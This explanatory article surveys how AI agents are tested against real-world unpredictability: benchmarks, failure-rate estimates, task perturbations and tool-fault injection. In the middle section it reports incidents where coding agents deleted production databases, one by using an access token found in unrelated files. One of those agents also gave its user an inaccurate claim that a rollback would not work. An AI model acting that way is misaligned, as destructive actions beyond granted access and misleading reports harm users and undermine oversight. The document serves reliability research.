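# Testing AI Agents Against Real-World Unpredictability

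## What production edge cases are and why ordinary agent tests miss them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps by calling tools, such as a database query, a web browser or a payment system, and reacting to what they return. Companies use agents to answer customers, write and run code, and manage files and accounts. Before release, developers usually test an agent on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known correct outcomes, and report the share it completes. An agent can do well on the benchmark and still fail often in production, the engineering term for use by real users. In production, people write unclearly, services time out or return stale data, and occasionally a situation arises that no test author thought of.

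### The agent loop and how benchmarks score it

An agent works in a loop. It receives an instruction, then either writes a message or issues a tool call, a structured request such as "return this item from this order". The software around the model executes the call and returns an observation, which may be data, a confirmation or an error. The model reads the observation and everything before it, then chooses the next step, until the agent or the user ends the exchange. Because each step builds on the record of earlier ones, misreading one order number near the start can make every later step wrong.

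Much of the research on agent reliability uses the same two benchmarks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks. In each task, the agent follows a written company policy, uses database tools and talks with a simulated user, a second language model that plays the customer. An attempt passes if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed.

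*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Each has one short answer that a program can check by near-exact matching. Human respondents got 92% right and GPT-4 with plugins got 15%, though the best agent in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later reached 64.8% on the public validation questions.

In one τ-bench task, the simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, and will settle for whichever saves more money if only one is possible. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the water bottle, refunded to the right card, and if its messages include the two amounts the customer wanted to compare. The steps it takes don't affect the score. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could therefore issue the return without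 the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the policy, and still pass. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) uses the same scoring and acknowledges that it overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction.

Automatic scoring needs a single correct outcome, so the test author has to remove much of what makes production hard. If a customer's instructions omitted the preferred payment method, for instance, the simulated user might answer differently from run to run, and the database would end in different states. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote the instructions, ran each retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent, and inspected the tasks with low success rates until they were satisfied that no ambiguity remained. They also chose the simplest database designs and policies they could. Each tool is a deterministic program that always returns the same result for the same call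 on the same data, so only the conversation varies between repeated runs.

GAIA is less sealed because its agents browse the live web, where pages change and sometimes fail to load. But each of its questions also has only one unambiguous answer, all are in English, and none requires any action on a website beyond clicking. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, describe the common assumption as a "clean interface" with stable rules, reliable tools and one explicit goal. They list four conditions that benchmarks under-emphasise: goals with unstated constraints, surroundings that change mid-task, unreliable signals, and changes in the agent itself, such as a provider updating the model or a tool mid-task.

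### Rare, unfamiliar and merely untested

Researchers often describe inputs that a model handles badly as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those in a reference set. The term is vague unless the set is specified. For a language model, the set could be the pretraining text, the fine-tuning examples or the test suite. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the training distributions and the deployment distribution are separate, interact and are often only partly observable. Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data, so most claims they can defend concern the test suite.

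An edge case is a rare situation in production that the ordinary test suite does not represent. The long tail is the collection of situations that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of use. Suppose that 1,000 kinds of request each account for one conversation in 10,000. Together they make up a tenth of all use. A suite of 115 tasks drawn at random from production would contain eleven or twelve of these requests, but it would have only about a 1% chance of including any particular kind. Even a representative suite of that size would leave nearly all of the tail untested.

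A common typo shows why these terms need separating. Customers write "cancle my order" every day, but a test author who writes clean English may never include it. The typo is then out-of-distribution for the test suite, but almost certainly not for the training data, since web text is full of misspellings. It is too common to be an edge case, but it still matters. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) notes that most evaluations assume error-free input, and reports that simulated typing errors consistently lowered performance, particularly on tasks that require generating text or reasoning. A tester who looks only for exotic situations will miss this one. Tests can also include requests that users rarely make. One GAIA question asks which member of a certain group of astronauts spent the least time in space, which hardly any user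 of an assistant will ever want to know.

### Noise, faults, rare cases and attacks

A typo is noise, a small random variation that doesn't change what the user is asking for. A fault is a failure in a tool or service the agent depends on, such as a timeout or a price lookup that returns last year's figures. Testers can inject faults deliberately. In an ordinary rare case, every component works as designed but the circumstances are unusual, as when a customer wants a refund to a card the bank has since cancelled. An attacker's input, such as a web page with hidden instructions for the agent, is unlike the other three because it is designed to make the agent misbehave.

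Attacks need separate treatment partly because their frequency depends on how the agent performs. An attacker searches for a weakness and returns to it, so a hostile input becomes more common the more often the agent fails on it, and past frequencies are a poor guide to future ones. Ordinary errors such as misspellings do not become more common when an agent handles them badly. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) also separates security, which requires analysis of a malicious actor, from reliability, which an assessor can study in benign conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) likewise leave attacks out of their measurements in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which found that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy.

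Real incidents do not always fall neatly under one of these labels. In July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, with records on some 1,200 executives and about as many companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion happened during a declared code freeze, and that the agent, when its user Jason Lemkin questioned it, attributed the act to panic over empty query results. That explanation is weak evidence. The same agent had told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, and he then recovered the data himself. The account published by SaaStr gives a firmer cause: development and production shared one database, so commands issued during development ran against live records. Nobody attacked the system and neither account describes a broken tool, which makes this an ordinary rare case. (Neither explains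 why the queries came back empty, however. If a tool wrongly returned nothing, a fault set the episode off.)

A deletion in April 2026 more clearly began with a fault. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the coding agent Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work for the car-rental software company PocketOS in a staging environment, a private area for testing code. It hit a credential mismatch, searched unrelated files, found an access token and used it to delete the production database. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, adds that the token gave access to the customer's entire account, and that deletions made through the programming interface took effect immediately, while those made in the dashboard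 could be undone for 48 hours. A benchmark whose tools all work as expected would contain neither the mismatched credential nor the stray token. Still, a failure rate can't be calculated from these two incidents, because neither comes with a count of comparable sessions that ended without harm.

### The production failure rate

The quantity of interest is how often the agent fails in actual use. Software engineers approach it through the operational profile, the probability distribution of the demands that a system meets in the field, a notion that *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) credits to Musa's work of 1993. Divide all use into K situations. Let p stand for a situation's share of use and f for the agent's failure rate in it. Then:

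production failure rate = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + p_K f_K

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies this sum to systems built from language-model agents. One consequence of the sum is that a model has no single failure rate, a point central to Zhao's argument in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026). Two customers can run the same software and experience different rates because their shares differ.

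Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls per task, and each call has an independent 2% chance of a fault. The chance that a task meets no fault is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so about 33% of tasks meet at least one. If the agent succeeds on 90% of tasks without faults and 45% of tasks with them, its overall success rate is 0.67 × 0.90 + 0.33 × 0.45, or about 75%. The agent would fail 10% of tasks in a benchmark with perfect tools, but about 25% in real use.

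A fault rate per call is not enough to predict what users will see, because overall success also depends on the length of the task and on whether faults cluster. With 5 calls per task, overall success would be about 86%, and with 50 it would be about 61%. These figures assume that faults are independent, but real outages tend to cluster. If the 2% came entirely from long outages that hit every call in a task, only about 2% of tasks would meet a fault, and overall success would stay near 88% even if the agent failed all of them.

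The sum also shows why a count of known defects is a poor measure of reliability. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults would lower the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would lower it by 0.2. A developer who finds an edge case learns that some f is high, but the importance of that edge case depends on p, which a test designed to provoke failures does not by itself measure.

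A benchmark can measure each situation correctly and still give the wrong success rate for production if it misjudges how often each situation occurs. Zhao reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions resemble the easier set and the rest resemble the harder one, expected accuracy is about 87%. If the proportions are reversed, the same model's expected accuracy is about 59%.

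Leaving a situation out of the tests does more damage, because the score doesn't show that anything is missing. It implicitly assumes that the agent fails there about as often as it does elsewhere. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models read official hazard statements from saved web pages about chemicals. On substances with a single hazard statement, no model failed in any run. On substances with two or more, the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30 of 70 runs. A suite with only single-statement substances would have given that model a perfect score. But if 80% of requests involved substances with two or more statements, as the researchers assumed, it would fail on roughly a third of all requests. The study covered only nine substances, so the exact rates deserve little weight.

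Grading errors can raise or lower an agent's score. A 2025 audit by Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks, including incorrect answer keys and ambiguous specifications. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, measured accuracy rose significantly across the models they tested, which suggests that good work had been marked as failure. The opposite error, which raises the score, occurs when an agent returns an item without the customer's consent and still passes. Running more trials does not fix grading errors because, as Zhao notes, extra observations reduce sampling uncertainty but do not correct a biased judge or an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

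This failure rate also counts a deleted database and an unresolved billing query as one failure each. An assessor can fix this by computing the sum separately for each level of severity. For example, Zhao sketches a criterion that accepts a customer-support model only if the upper 95% confidence bound on serious failures per billing dispute is below 2.5%. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety score out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time but otherwise causes catastrophic harm would look good on average.

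## Altering tasks while keeping them solvable

Testers can bring production conditions into a test by changing a benchmark task that an agent usually completes and running it again. Researchers call the change a perturbation. It may be a typo in the request, a missing detail or a misleading description of a tool. If the tester still knows the correct outcome, the fall in the score shows how much the change hurts the agent's performance.

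In one τ-bench task, a customer will settle for a return or an exchange, whichever saves more money. If the customer misspells "bottle", the agent should still return the water bottle, so the original answer key still applies. If the tester deletes the wish to save money, the request no longer gives a reason to prefer the return, but an agent that reasonably chooses the exchange fails under the original answer key. An altered task is solvable if there is still at least one way to reach a correct outcome. If some tasks have no correct outcome the agent can reach, the score reflects the tester's mistakes as well as the agent's.

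### Metamorphic testing and CheckList

Software testers faced a related problem long before language models. A test oracle is their term for whatever decides that an output is correct, and many programs have no practical one. For example, it is hard to confirm by hand that a route through a large network is the shortest. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed running the program again on a related input and comparing the two outputs. Swapping the start and the destination should leave the shortest distance unchanged, so two different distances reveal a bug even if the tester doesn't know the correct one. They noted that the swap is invalid in a directed graph, where a connection may run only one way.

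A rule of this kind is called a metamorphic relation. For two inputs x₁ and x₂ and a program f, it has the form

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

If the inputs satisfy relation Rᵢ, the outputs should satisfy relation Rₒ. For a language model, Rᵢ might be "x₂ paraphrases x₁" and Rₒ might be "the two answers are the same".

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea to language models with a method called CheckList. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, and a directional test makes one that should shift the answer in a known way. Google's commercial sentiment classifier failed 20.8% of the invariance tests that only swapped one place name for another. In a directional test, the researchers added phrases such as "You are lame." to tweets addressed to airlines, and the classifier rated 34.6% of the tweets noticeably more positive.

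These tests need no labelled answers, but they do rely on each edit affecting the correct answer as the tester expects. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) measured how often that assumption fails. They collected 191 relations from earlier papers, implemented 36 and ran about 560,000 tests on three models, including GPT-4. On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of tests. The researchers then examined 937 violations by hand and judged only about 60% to be real faults.

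Most of the remaining failures came from flaws in the tests. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains that a misspelling can turn one word into another, a paraphrase can shift the meaning, and two different answers can both be acceptable. If the hand-checked sample is representative, the true failure rate is closer to 11% than 18%. The models are old, but using newer ones would not fix a test whose paraphrase changes the question.

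Testing with metamorphic relations alone can miss errors, because a program that gives the same wrong answer twice passes an invariance test. An agent benchmark already has an answer key, so a perturbed task can catch these errors too. The tester has to show that the key, or a suitably adapted version of it, still fits the changed task.

### How AgentPerturb builds its tasks

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, published in October 2026, organise perturbations by what the tester changes and how. The four targets are the user's request, the procedures the agent should follow, the context carried over from earlier conversation, and the tool contract, meaning the names, descriptions and argument formats of the tools. Changes to a tool's contract differ from changes to the results it returns, which other benchmarks such as ToolMaze disturb. Each target can have something missing,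 redundant or incorrect, which gives 12 families. The researchers illustrate all of them with one programming task:

| Target | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Omit how long a cache should keep its data | Append an earlier request about deployment | Name the "release" branch instead of "main" |
| Procedures | Omit a required approval | Leave an obsolete review process beside the current one | Put merging before testing |
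| Carried-over context | Drop an earlier error trace | Include talk about an unrelated project | Attribute a setting to the wrong module |
| Tool contract | Hide a required argument | List duplicate names for one operation | Advertise "search-code" when the server expects "search_code" |

Construction takes four steps. First, a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reads the clean task and chooses a target and a type that fit it. Next, a language model writes the edit from worked examples and a list of permitted tricks. The model's instructions forbid changing any number, date, name or output requirement to a different value.

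In the third step, the researchers adapt the grading where necessary. If the edit removes essential information, they attach a note that lets the agent ask for it, and a simulated user supplies it. Otherwise, they leave the benchmark's own grader unchanged. Because that grader checks the final answer or the final state of the environment, nobody has to rewrite a list of correct steps.

Finally, a second language model that took no part in writing the edit checks that only the declared target has changed, that the goal and expected answer are the same as before, that at least one route to that answer remains, and that the task still runs. The pipeline rejects and regenerates any edit that fails a check.

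Xu and colleagues applied this to 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents contains professional work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and its grader gives partial credit. Toolathlon contains long tasks across realistic software applications, graded pass or fail. Each task has one perturbed version per family, so each of the ten models ran 25 clean and 300 perturbed episodes on each benchmark, all using the same agent software.

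The design has two weaknesses. First, it uses only the 25 of 79 Toolathlon tasks for which every run finished within the computing budget, which probably favours shorter tasks. Second, it compares all 12 versions of a task with a single clean run. APEX-Agents tasks come with no earlier conversation, so the editing model invents a plausible one and then corrupts it. If the clean run contained no invented conversation, the scores for carried-over context reflect both the corruption and the extra text.

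### What the perturbations cost

The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon. To compare models that start from different levels, the researchers use relative degradation, the share of the clean score that a model loses: (clean − perturbed) / clean. By that measure the average losses were 21.8% and 26.4%. Every model lost something on both benchmarks, but the amounts varied widely:

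| Model | APEX-Agents, clean → perturbed | Loss | Toolathlon, clean → perturbed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |
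| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 → 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 → 7.1 | 40.8% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest clean score of all ten models on APEX-Agents but lost almost half of it when the tasks were altered, so clean scores alone could mislead a buyer. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max had identical clean scores, but Qwen3.8-Max lost nearly three times as much. A small loss doesn't make a model dependable either. Kimi-K3 lost only 2.5% on APEX-Agents, but its score was a poor 40.

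Differences of a few points mean little, however. Each model ran each version once, so one pass-or-fail task moves a clean Toolathlon score by four points. (GPT-5.6-Sol's clean score of 34.0 is not a multiple of four, and no number of passes out of 25 or fewer tasks would produce it.)

General capability explains only part of the variation. Xu and colleagues compared the losses with each model family's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests. The three highest-scoring models, GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3, lost less than half as much as the other seven on average. But across all ten the correlation was weak and not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on the index, and on APEX-Agents one lost over ten times as much as the other. (DeepSeek-V4-Pro also selected the perturbations and apparently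 wrote them, which might have helped it to see through them. Its loss on Toolathlon was close to average, though, so any such advantage was not consistent.)

Perturbation can also make successful runs more expensive. Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) on average under perturbation, and its successes per million tokens fell by 44%. The median successful run used almost the same number of tokens as before. The increase came from a few runs in which the agent repeated steps without making progress, so a company would notice it in the monthly bill before noticing it in a typical conversation.

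The researchers also read 30 failed runs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash on tasks it had completed in the clean run. In 27 of them, the agent never said that anything might be wrong. Two agents expressed passing doubt, and one stated a problem, concluded that it could not finish and stopped without asking the user. None suspected that someone had altered its instructions, context or tools. The most common first error, in 13 cases, was accepting a corrupted value and using it in the rest of the work.

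This is good evidence that the model can fail without voicing suspicion, but weaker evidence that lack of suspicion causes failure. The audit excludes the perturbed runs that succeeded, and those agents may not have voiced suspicion either. With only one run per condition, some of the 30 cases might also have failed on a second clean attempt. The audit also leaves much of the drop in scores unexamined. On APEX-Agents, the model's average fell by 41 points over 300 perturbed runs, equivalent to about 120 complete failures, but only ten of the audited cases come from there. These figures could be consistent if most runs lost partial credit without failing outright.

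### AgentNoiseBench: noise chosen to do harm

AgentPerturb derives its categories from the inputs an agent receives. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) derived theirs from logs of people using agents. They labelled the noise by hand, counted how often each kind occurred, and kept the kinds that were both common and disruptive to the conversation.

The changes on the user's side are ambiguous instructions, inconsistent instructions, redundant information, topic drift, and probing the limits of what the agent knows or may do. The changes on the tool's side are outright failures, incomplete responses, false data, misleading hints, and irrelevant extra data. In a flight-booking example, the misleading hint is a note in the reservation record that passengers on similar routes "can often bring extra baggage without fees".

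A language model, the generator, writes the noise. The researchers left the generator itself unchanged and searched for the system prompt, the standing instructions, that made its noise most damaging to a strong reference agent. They give o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, as their example of such an agent. Formally, they look for

θ* = arg max over θ of L(A, G(x; θ)), subject to S(G(x; θ)) = 1

Here x is a clean input, either a user's instruction or a tool's response, and θ is the system prompt. G(x; θ) is the noisy version that the generator writes, A is the reference agent, and L measures how far its performance drops. S equals 1 if the task is still solvable and 0 if not. Without S, the search could succeed by simply deleting everything the agent needs. The fairness of the test therefore depends on S, but the paper doesn't describe how the researchers compute it.

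They then froze θ* and used it for all 24 models. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, GPT-5.2 scored 0.81 on clean tasks, 0.61 with tool noise (a drop of about 25%) and 0.72 with user noise (a drop of about 11%). GPT-4.1 fell from 0.56 to 0.30 with tool noise and to 0.50 with user noise. Each score is an average over four attempts per task. Across models and settings, Wang and colleagues report an average drop of 20.8%. They too found no close link between reasoning ability and robustness. In most settings, models that reason at length before answering lost a larger share of their scores than models that do not. The researchers saw these reasoning models build elaborate justifications for the noise instead of discarding it.

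On τ²-bench, o3 lost the smallest share of its score of any model under each kind of noise, falling from 0.70 to 0.57 under one and 0.68 under the other. If o3 was the reference agent, the noise did the least harm to the model the researchers had optimised it against. Perhaps o3 is simply hard to disturb, but the result gives little reason to think that the search found the worst case for each model, or even for o3.

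Wang and colleagues also propose a stricter definition of success, under which a run succeeds only if the final outcome is right and every step is valid. Let v₁ to v_T be 1 for valid steps and 0 for invalid ones, and let r be 1 if the outcome is right and 0 if not. The run's score is v₁ × v₂ × … × v_T × r, so one invalid step makes it a failure. The τ-bench agent that returns an item without the customer's consent would fail under this definition. Applying it requires a person or model to judge every step correctly.

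The detailed results deserve less trust than the averages. For food-delivery tasks, GPT-5.2's clean score is 51.0 in the breakdown by user noise and 62.1 in the breakdown by tool noise. For o3, the two figures are 39.0 and 53.7. Compared with the lower figure, o3 scored 17 points higher when the user's request was padded with redundant information. In the airline tasks, the scores under boundary probing match the clean scores to the decimal for all 16 models listed, which is unlikely when agents behave somewhat randomly from run to run. The scores for ambiguous requests also match those for misleading tool output to within a tenth of a point for each model. Some columns may be copies of others. Any ranking of the individual noise types would then be unreliable, though the broad finding that noise lowers scores doesn't depend on these columns.

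### Hard cases for the solvability rule

A missing detail often changes what the agent ought to do. In one APEX-Agents task, the agent must calculate how much enterprise value (roughly the worth of a whole business, including its debt) an acquisition adds to the buyer. It must subtract the multiple of earnings the buyer pays from the multiple at which the buyer trades, then multiply by the target's earnings: (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars. Xu and colleagues deleted the buyer's trading multiple, 17.1, from the plan in the earlier conversation. The agent then computed the price of the acquisition, 4.5 × 466 = 2,097.0 million dollars, and reported it as the value added.

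This task passes the solvability rule because the agent could have either asked the user for the missing figure, 17.1, or found it in a slide deck it had at hand, where it appears twice. According to the description of the method, the agent must ask for the figure before it reaches the answer. But an agent that found it in the deck would have done better, since it would not have troubled the user, so a fair grader should accept both routes.

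If missing-information tests reward asking questions, an agent that asks about every detail would pass them all but exhaust its users. Testers can guard against this by also counting the questions an agent asks on clean tasks, where it already has the information it needs. These tests rely on a simulated user as well, whose answers may be more patient and complete than a real customer's.

In the programming example of incorrect information, the tester changes the branch in the user's request from "main" to "release". An agent that then works on "release" has done what the user asked, but it fails if the grader still expects the change on "main". This edit seems to break the method's own rule that the checking model should reject any edit that makes a different answer correct. It would be fair only if something else in the task, such as a written policy or an earlier message, showed that the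 user meant "main".

The same question arises with false data from tools. In Wang and colleagues' airline example, a customer asks how many suitcases a reservation allows. The true record shows one bag in economy class, but the perturbed record shows three bags in first class. The task is still solvable in a trivial sense, because the agent could answer "one". But unless a second source or a repeated call contradicts the record, the agent has no reason to give that answer, and a careful human clerk would also say three.

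A task can therefore count as solvable only if some sequence of actions completes it and the evidence available to the agent favours that sequence over the alternatives. AgentPerturb's checking instructions come close to this standard by requiring that the agent can detect or repair an incorrect detail from within the episode.

Contradictory instructions may leave no single right answer. Suppose a customer writes, "Cancel my flight today, and make sure I still have my seat on it." The agent could cancel, leave the booking alone or ask which the customer wants. Asking is best, but a grader that only compares the final database with one correct state can't score that choice correctly unless a simulated user then resolves the contradiction. Without such a user, the tester must accept several outcomes or drop the task.

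The published example of an inconsistent instruction in AgentNoiseBench contains no contradiction, so the task remains solvable. The customer thinks the baggage allowance is "either one or three suitcases" and asks the agent to confirm, and the agent can look it up. If the other inconsistent instructions are like this one, their scores measure how agents handle a hesitant customer. If the generator sometimes wrote true contradictions, agents may have failed some tasks that had no correct response.

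### Noise written and checked by language models

Both benchmarks use language models to write their perturbations, and AgentPerturb uses another to approve them. Automation makes hundreds of edits practical, but the checking model may miss the same changes in meaning as the writing model. Xu and colleagues do not report how many edits the checker rejected or how often human readers agreed with it. Those figures matter because, in a hand check by Cho and colleagues, some 40% of apparent failures were false alarms.

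The scores provide a partial check, without a judge, on whether the perturbed tasks are still solvable. All ten models faced the same perturbed tasks, and a model can't earn full credit on a task that has no correct solution. GPT-5.6-Sol lost only 5.7% of its score on APEX-Agents, so among the tasks it could otherwise do, probably no more than about one edit in twenty made success impossible. This estimate is rough because it relies on partial credit and single runs, and because gains on some tasks could hide losses on others. Even so, faulty edits can hardly explain why DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6% on the same tasks.

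The same reasoning gives less assurance for Toolathlon, where the smallest loss was 11.6%, and for tool noise on τ²-bench, where every model lost at least 18%. A substantial share of those noisy tool responses on τ²-bench could have left no fair way to succeed. For user noise on τ²-bench, o3 lost only 3%, which suggests that nearly all the altered requests were still solvable.

A solvable perturbation can still be unrealistic. AgentPerturb's instructions call for an edit that would mislead a careless agent but that a careful one would notice. They permit several kinds of redundancy, including at least 300 words of irrelevant backstory, and ban phrases such as "I think", "maybe" and "double-check". Real people who half remember a detail often write "I think", which usefully warns the reader that the detail may be wrong. Without such warnings, a test may be harder than the mistakes it imitates.

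AgentNoiseBench is more closely tied to real use because its categories, such as ambiguous requests, come from logs. But the researchers chose the wording within each category to confuse a strong model as much as possible, and the logs don't show that people phrase their requests that way. Neither benchmark estimates how often its situations occur in production, so a 20% drop under perturbation does not predict a 20% drop in use.

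Neither study compares its altered requests with a sample of messages from real users. A tester could give the same agents model-written ambiguous requests and real ones of the same kind, then check whether the failure rates match. Wang and colleagues themselves call for "organic noise", which researchers would have to collect from people using agents naturally, through crowdsourcing or pilot deployments.

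## Injecting tool failures, obvious and silent

To test how an agent copes with unreliable tools, a tester makes a tool fail on purpose, a technique called fault injection. The best-known example is Netflix's Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down the company's own live servers at random so engineers could see whether the service kept running. Engineers now call the deliberate breaking of a working system chaos engineering, and *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) applies it to language-model agents.

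When a call fails, an ordinary program does what its programmer specified, such as trying three times and then showing an error, whereas an agent can improvise. GitHub Next's *Agency is the New Resilience* presents this as an advantage, because an agent that finds data missing in one place will look for it in another. But when the agent at PocketOS ran into a mismatched credential, it improvised and ended up deleting a database. An agent can also carry a tool's wrong value into its later steps without anything crashing. The first sign of trouble may then be a support ticket a week later, as tianpan.co's *The Fault You Never Inject* (2026) points out.

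### Four kinds of failure

An explicit fault announces itself, for instance with an error code or a timeout. A silent fault is a response in valid form with wrong content. Either kind can be transient, meaning that it clears when the agent repeats the call, or permanent. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built a benchmark called ToolMaze around the four combinations, each of which calls for a different response:

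| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "Service temporarily unavailable": call the tool again | "Tool permanently removed": switch to another tool, or stop if there is none |
| Silent | A stock count of −5 that a second call corrects: notice, then call again | A stock count of −5 every time: notice, check, then switch or stop |

Suppose a shop manager asks an agent to bring the stock of a desk lamp up to 40 and to email the supplier the total cost. The shop has 12 lamps, and each costs $15, so the agent should order 28 lamps for $420. If the inventory tool returns −5 and the agent accepts it, the agent computes 40 − (−5) = 45, orders 45 lamps and emails a total of $675. No tool reports an error. An order for 45 lamps looks normal, so the agent's best chance of catching the mistake is when it first reads −5. If the fault is transient, repeating the call will return 12. If the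 call returns −5 again, the agent should try another tool, such as a warehouse count, or stop and tell the manager.

Even this case is somewhat ambiguous, because some inventory systems show a negative count when customers have ordered more than the shop has in stock. If five customers were waiting for lamps, 45 would be the right number to order.

### How ToolMaze fixes faults in advance

If tool calls fail at random, luck affects the score. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that repeats every failed call looks robust when the fault happens to clear, while a sensible recovery can earn nothing if the fault persists. ToolMaze avoids this by setting each fault in advance and recording every valid way around it.

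Each task starts as a graph in which the nodes are tool calls and the arrows show which calls use another call's output. For example, if the task is to find the price of Apple shares in euros, one route fetches the price in dollars and converts it, while another calls a single tool that quotes in euros. Because the graph includes both routes, a grader can tell whether an agent took a valid alternative route when its currency converter failed.

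The 400 tasks are divided into four levels of complexity, with 100 tasks in each. The simplest tasks require a single chain of calls with no alternatives. At the second level, one step has a substitute, which may be a single tool or a short series of calls. At the third, one series of calls can replace another. The most complex tasks combine these patterns and have six valid routes on average.

A language model first assembles each graph from a library of 270 simulated tools, and then a model writes the user's request. An independent model tries to reconstruct the graph from the request alone, and the researchers discard the task if the two graphs differ.

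They also write the faulty response in advance, so every model receives the same one. When several tools could do the same step, the fault applies only to the first one the agent calls, so an agent can't avoid it by luck. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) also uses fixed fault plans, which let a tester replay an episode exactly.

Zhu and colleagues report three measures:

- The success rate is the share of tasks that the agent handles correctly. If a fault is permanent and there is no way around it, the correct outcome is to stop and report the problem.
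- The recovery rate covers only runs that met the fault. It is the share in which the agent made a valid recovery, even if it later failed for another reason.
- The recovery cost measures wasted calls.

For one run that met the fault, the recovery cost is

cost = 1 − s × c* / max(c, c*)

where c is the number of calls from the fault to the end, c* is the fewest that would have sufficed, and s is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if not. An agent that succeeds with eight calls where four would do has a cost of 0.5. A failed run has a cost of 1.

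The recovery cost can mislead because the researchers average it over all runs and count those that never encountered the fault as zero. With an explicit transient fault and one replaceable step, Qwen3.5-35B succeeded on 38% of tasks and GLM-5.1 on 70%, yet Qwen3.5-35B had the lower average recovery cost, 24% against 29%. Its recovery rate implies that it encountered the fault in only 59 of the 100 tasks, compared with 95 for GLM-5.1. It looks more efficient largely because it often failed to reach the faulty tool.

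### Results without a warning

Under ToolMaze's standard prompt, which doesn't mention that tools may fail, seven of the nine models had these success rates (in per cent):

| Model | No fault | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8 | 60.0 | 32.5 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
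| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8 | 68.0 | 34.8 | 12.0 | 9.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 | 36.5 | 22.8 | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0 | 42.3 | 18.8 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 41.5 | 40.5 | 16.5 | 6.3 | 4.5 |

An error that cleared on a second try barely lowered the scores of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the two Qwen models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score without injected faults but lost 28 points with this one, and it made a valid recovery in only about 60% of the runs where the error occurred.

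When an explicit fault was permanent, success depended heavily on whether another route existed. When one step could be replaced, DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded on 68% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 55%. On single chains, which have no other route and where the agent should stop, none of the nine models succeeded on more than 9%. In one such failure, the agent kept calling later tools after the broken one. The prompt probably contributed, because it included an instruction to complete every sub-task but no guidance on when to give up.

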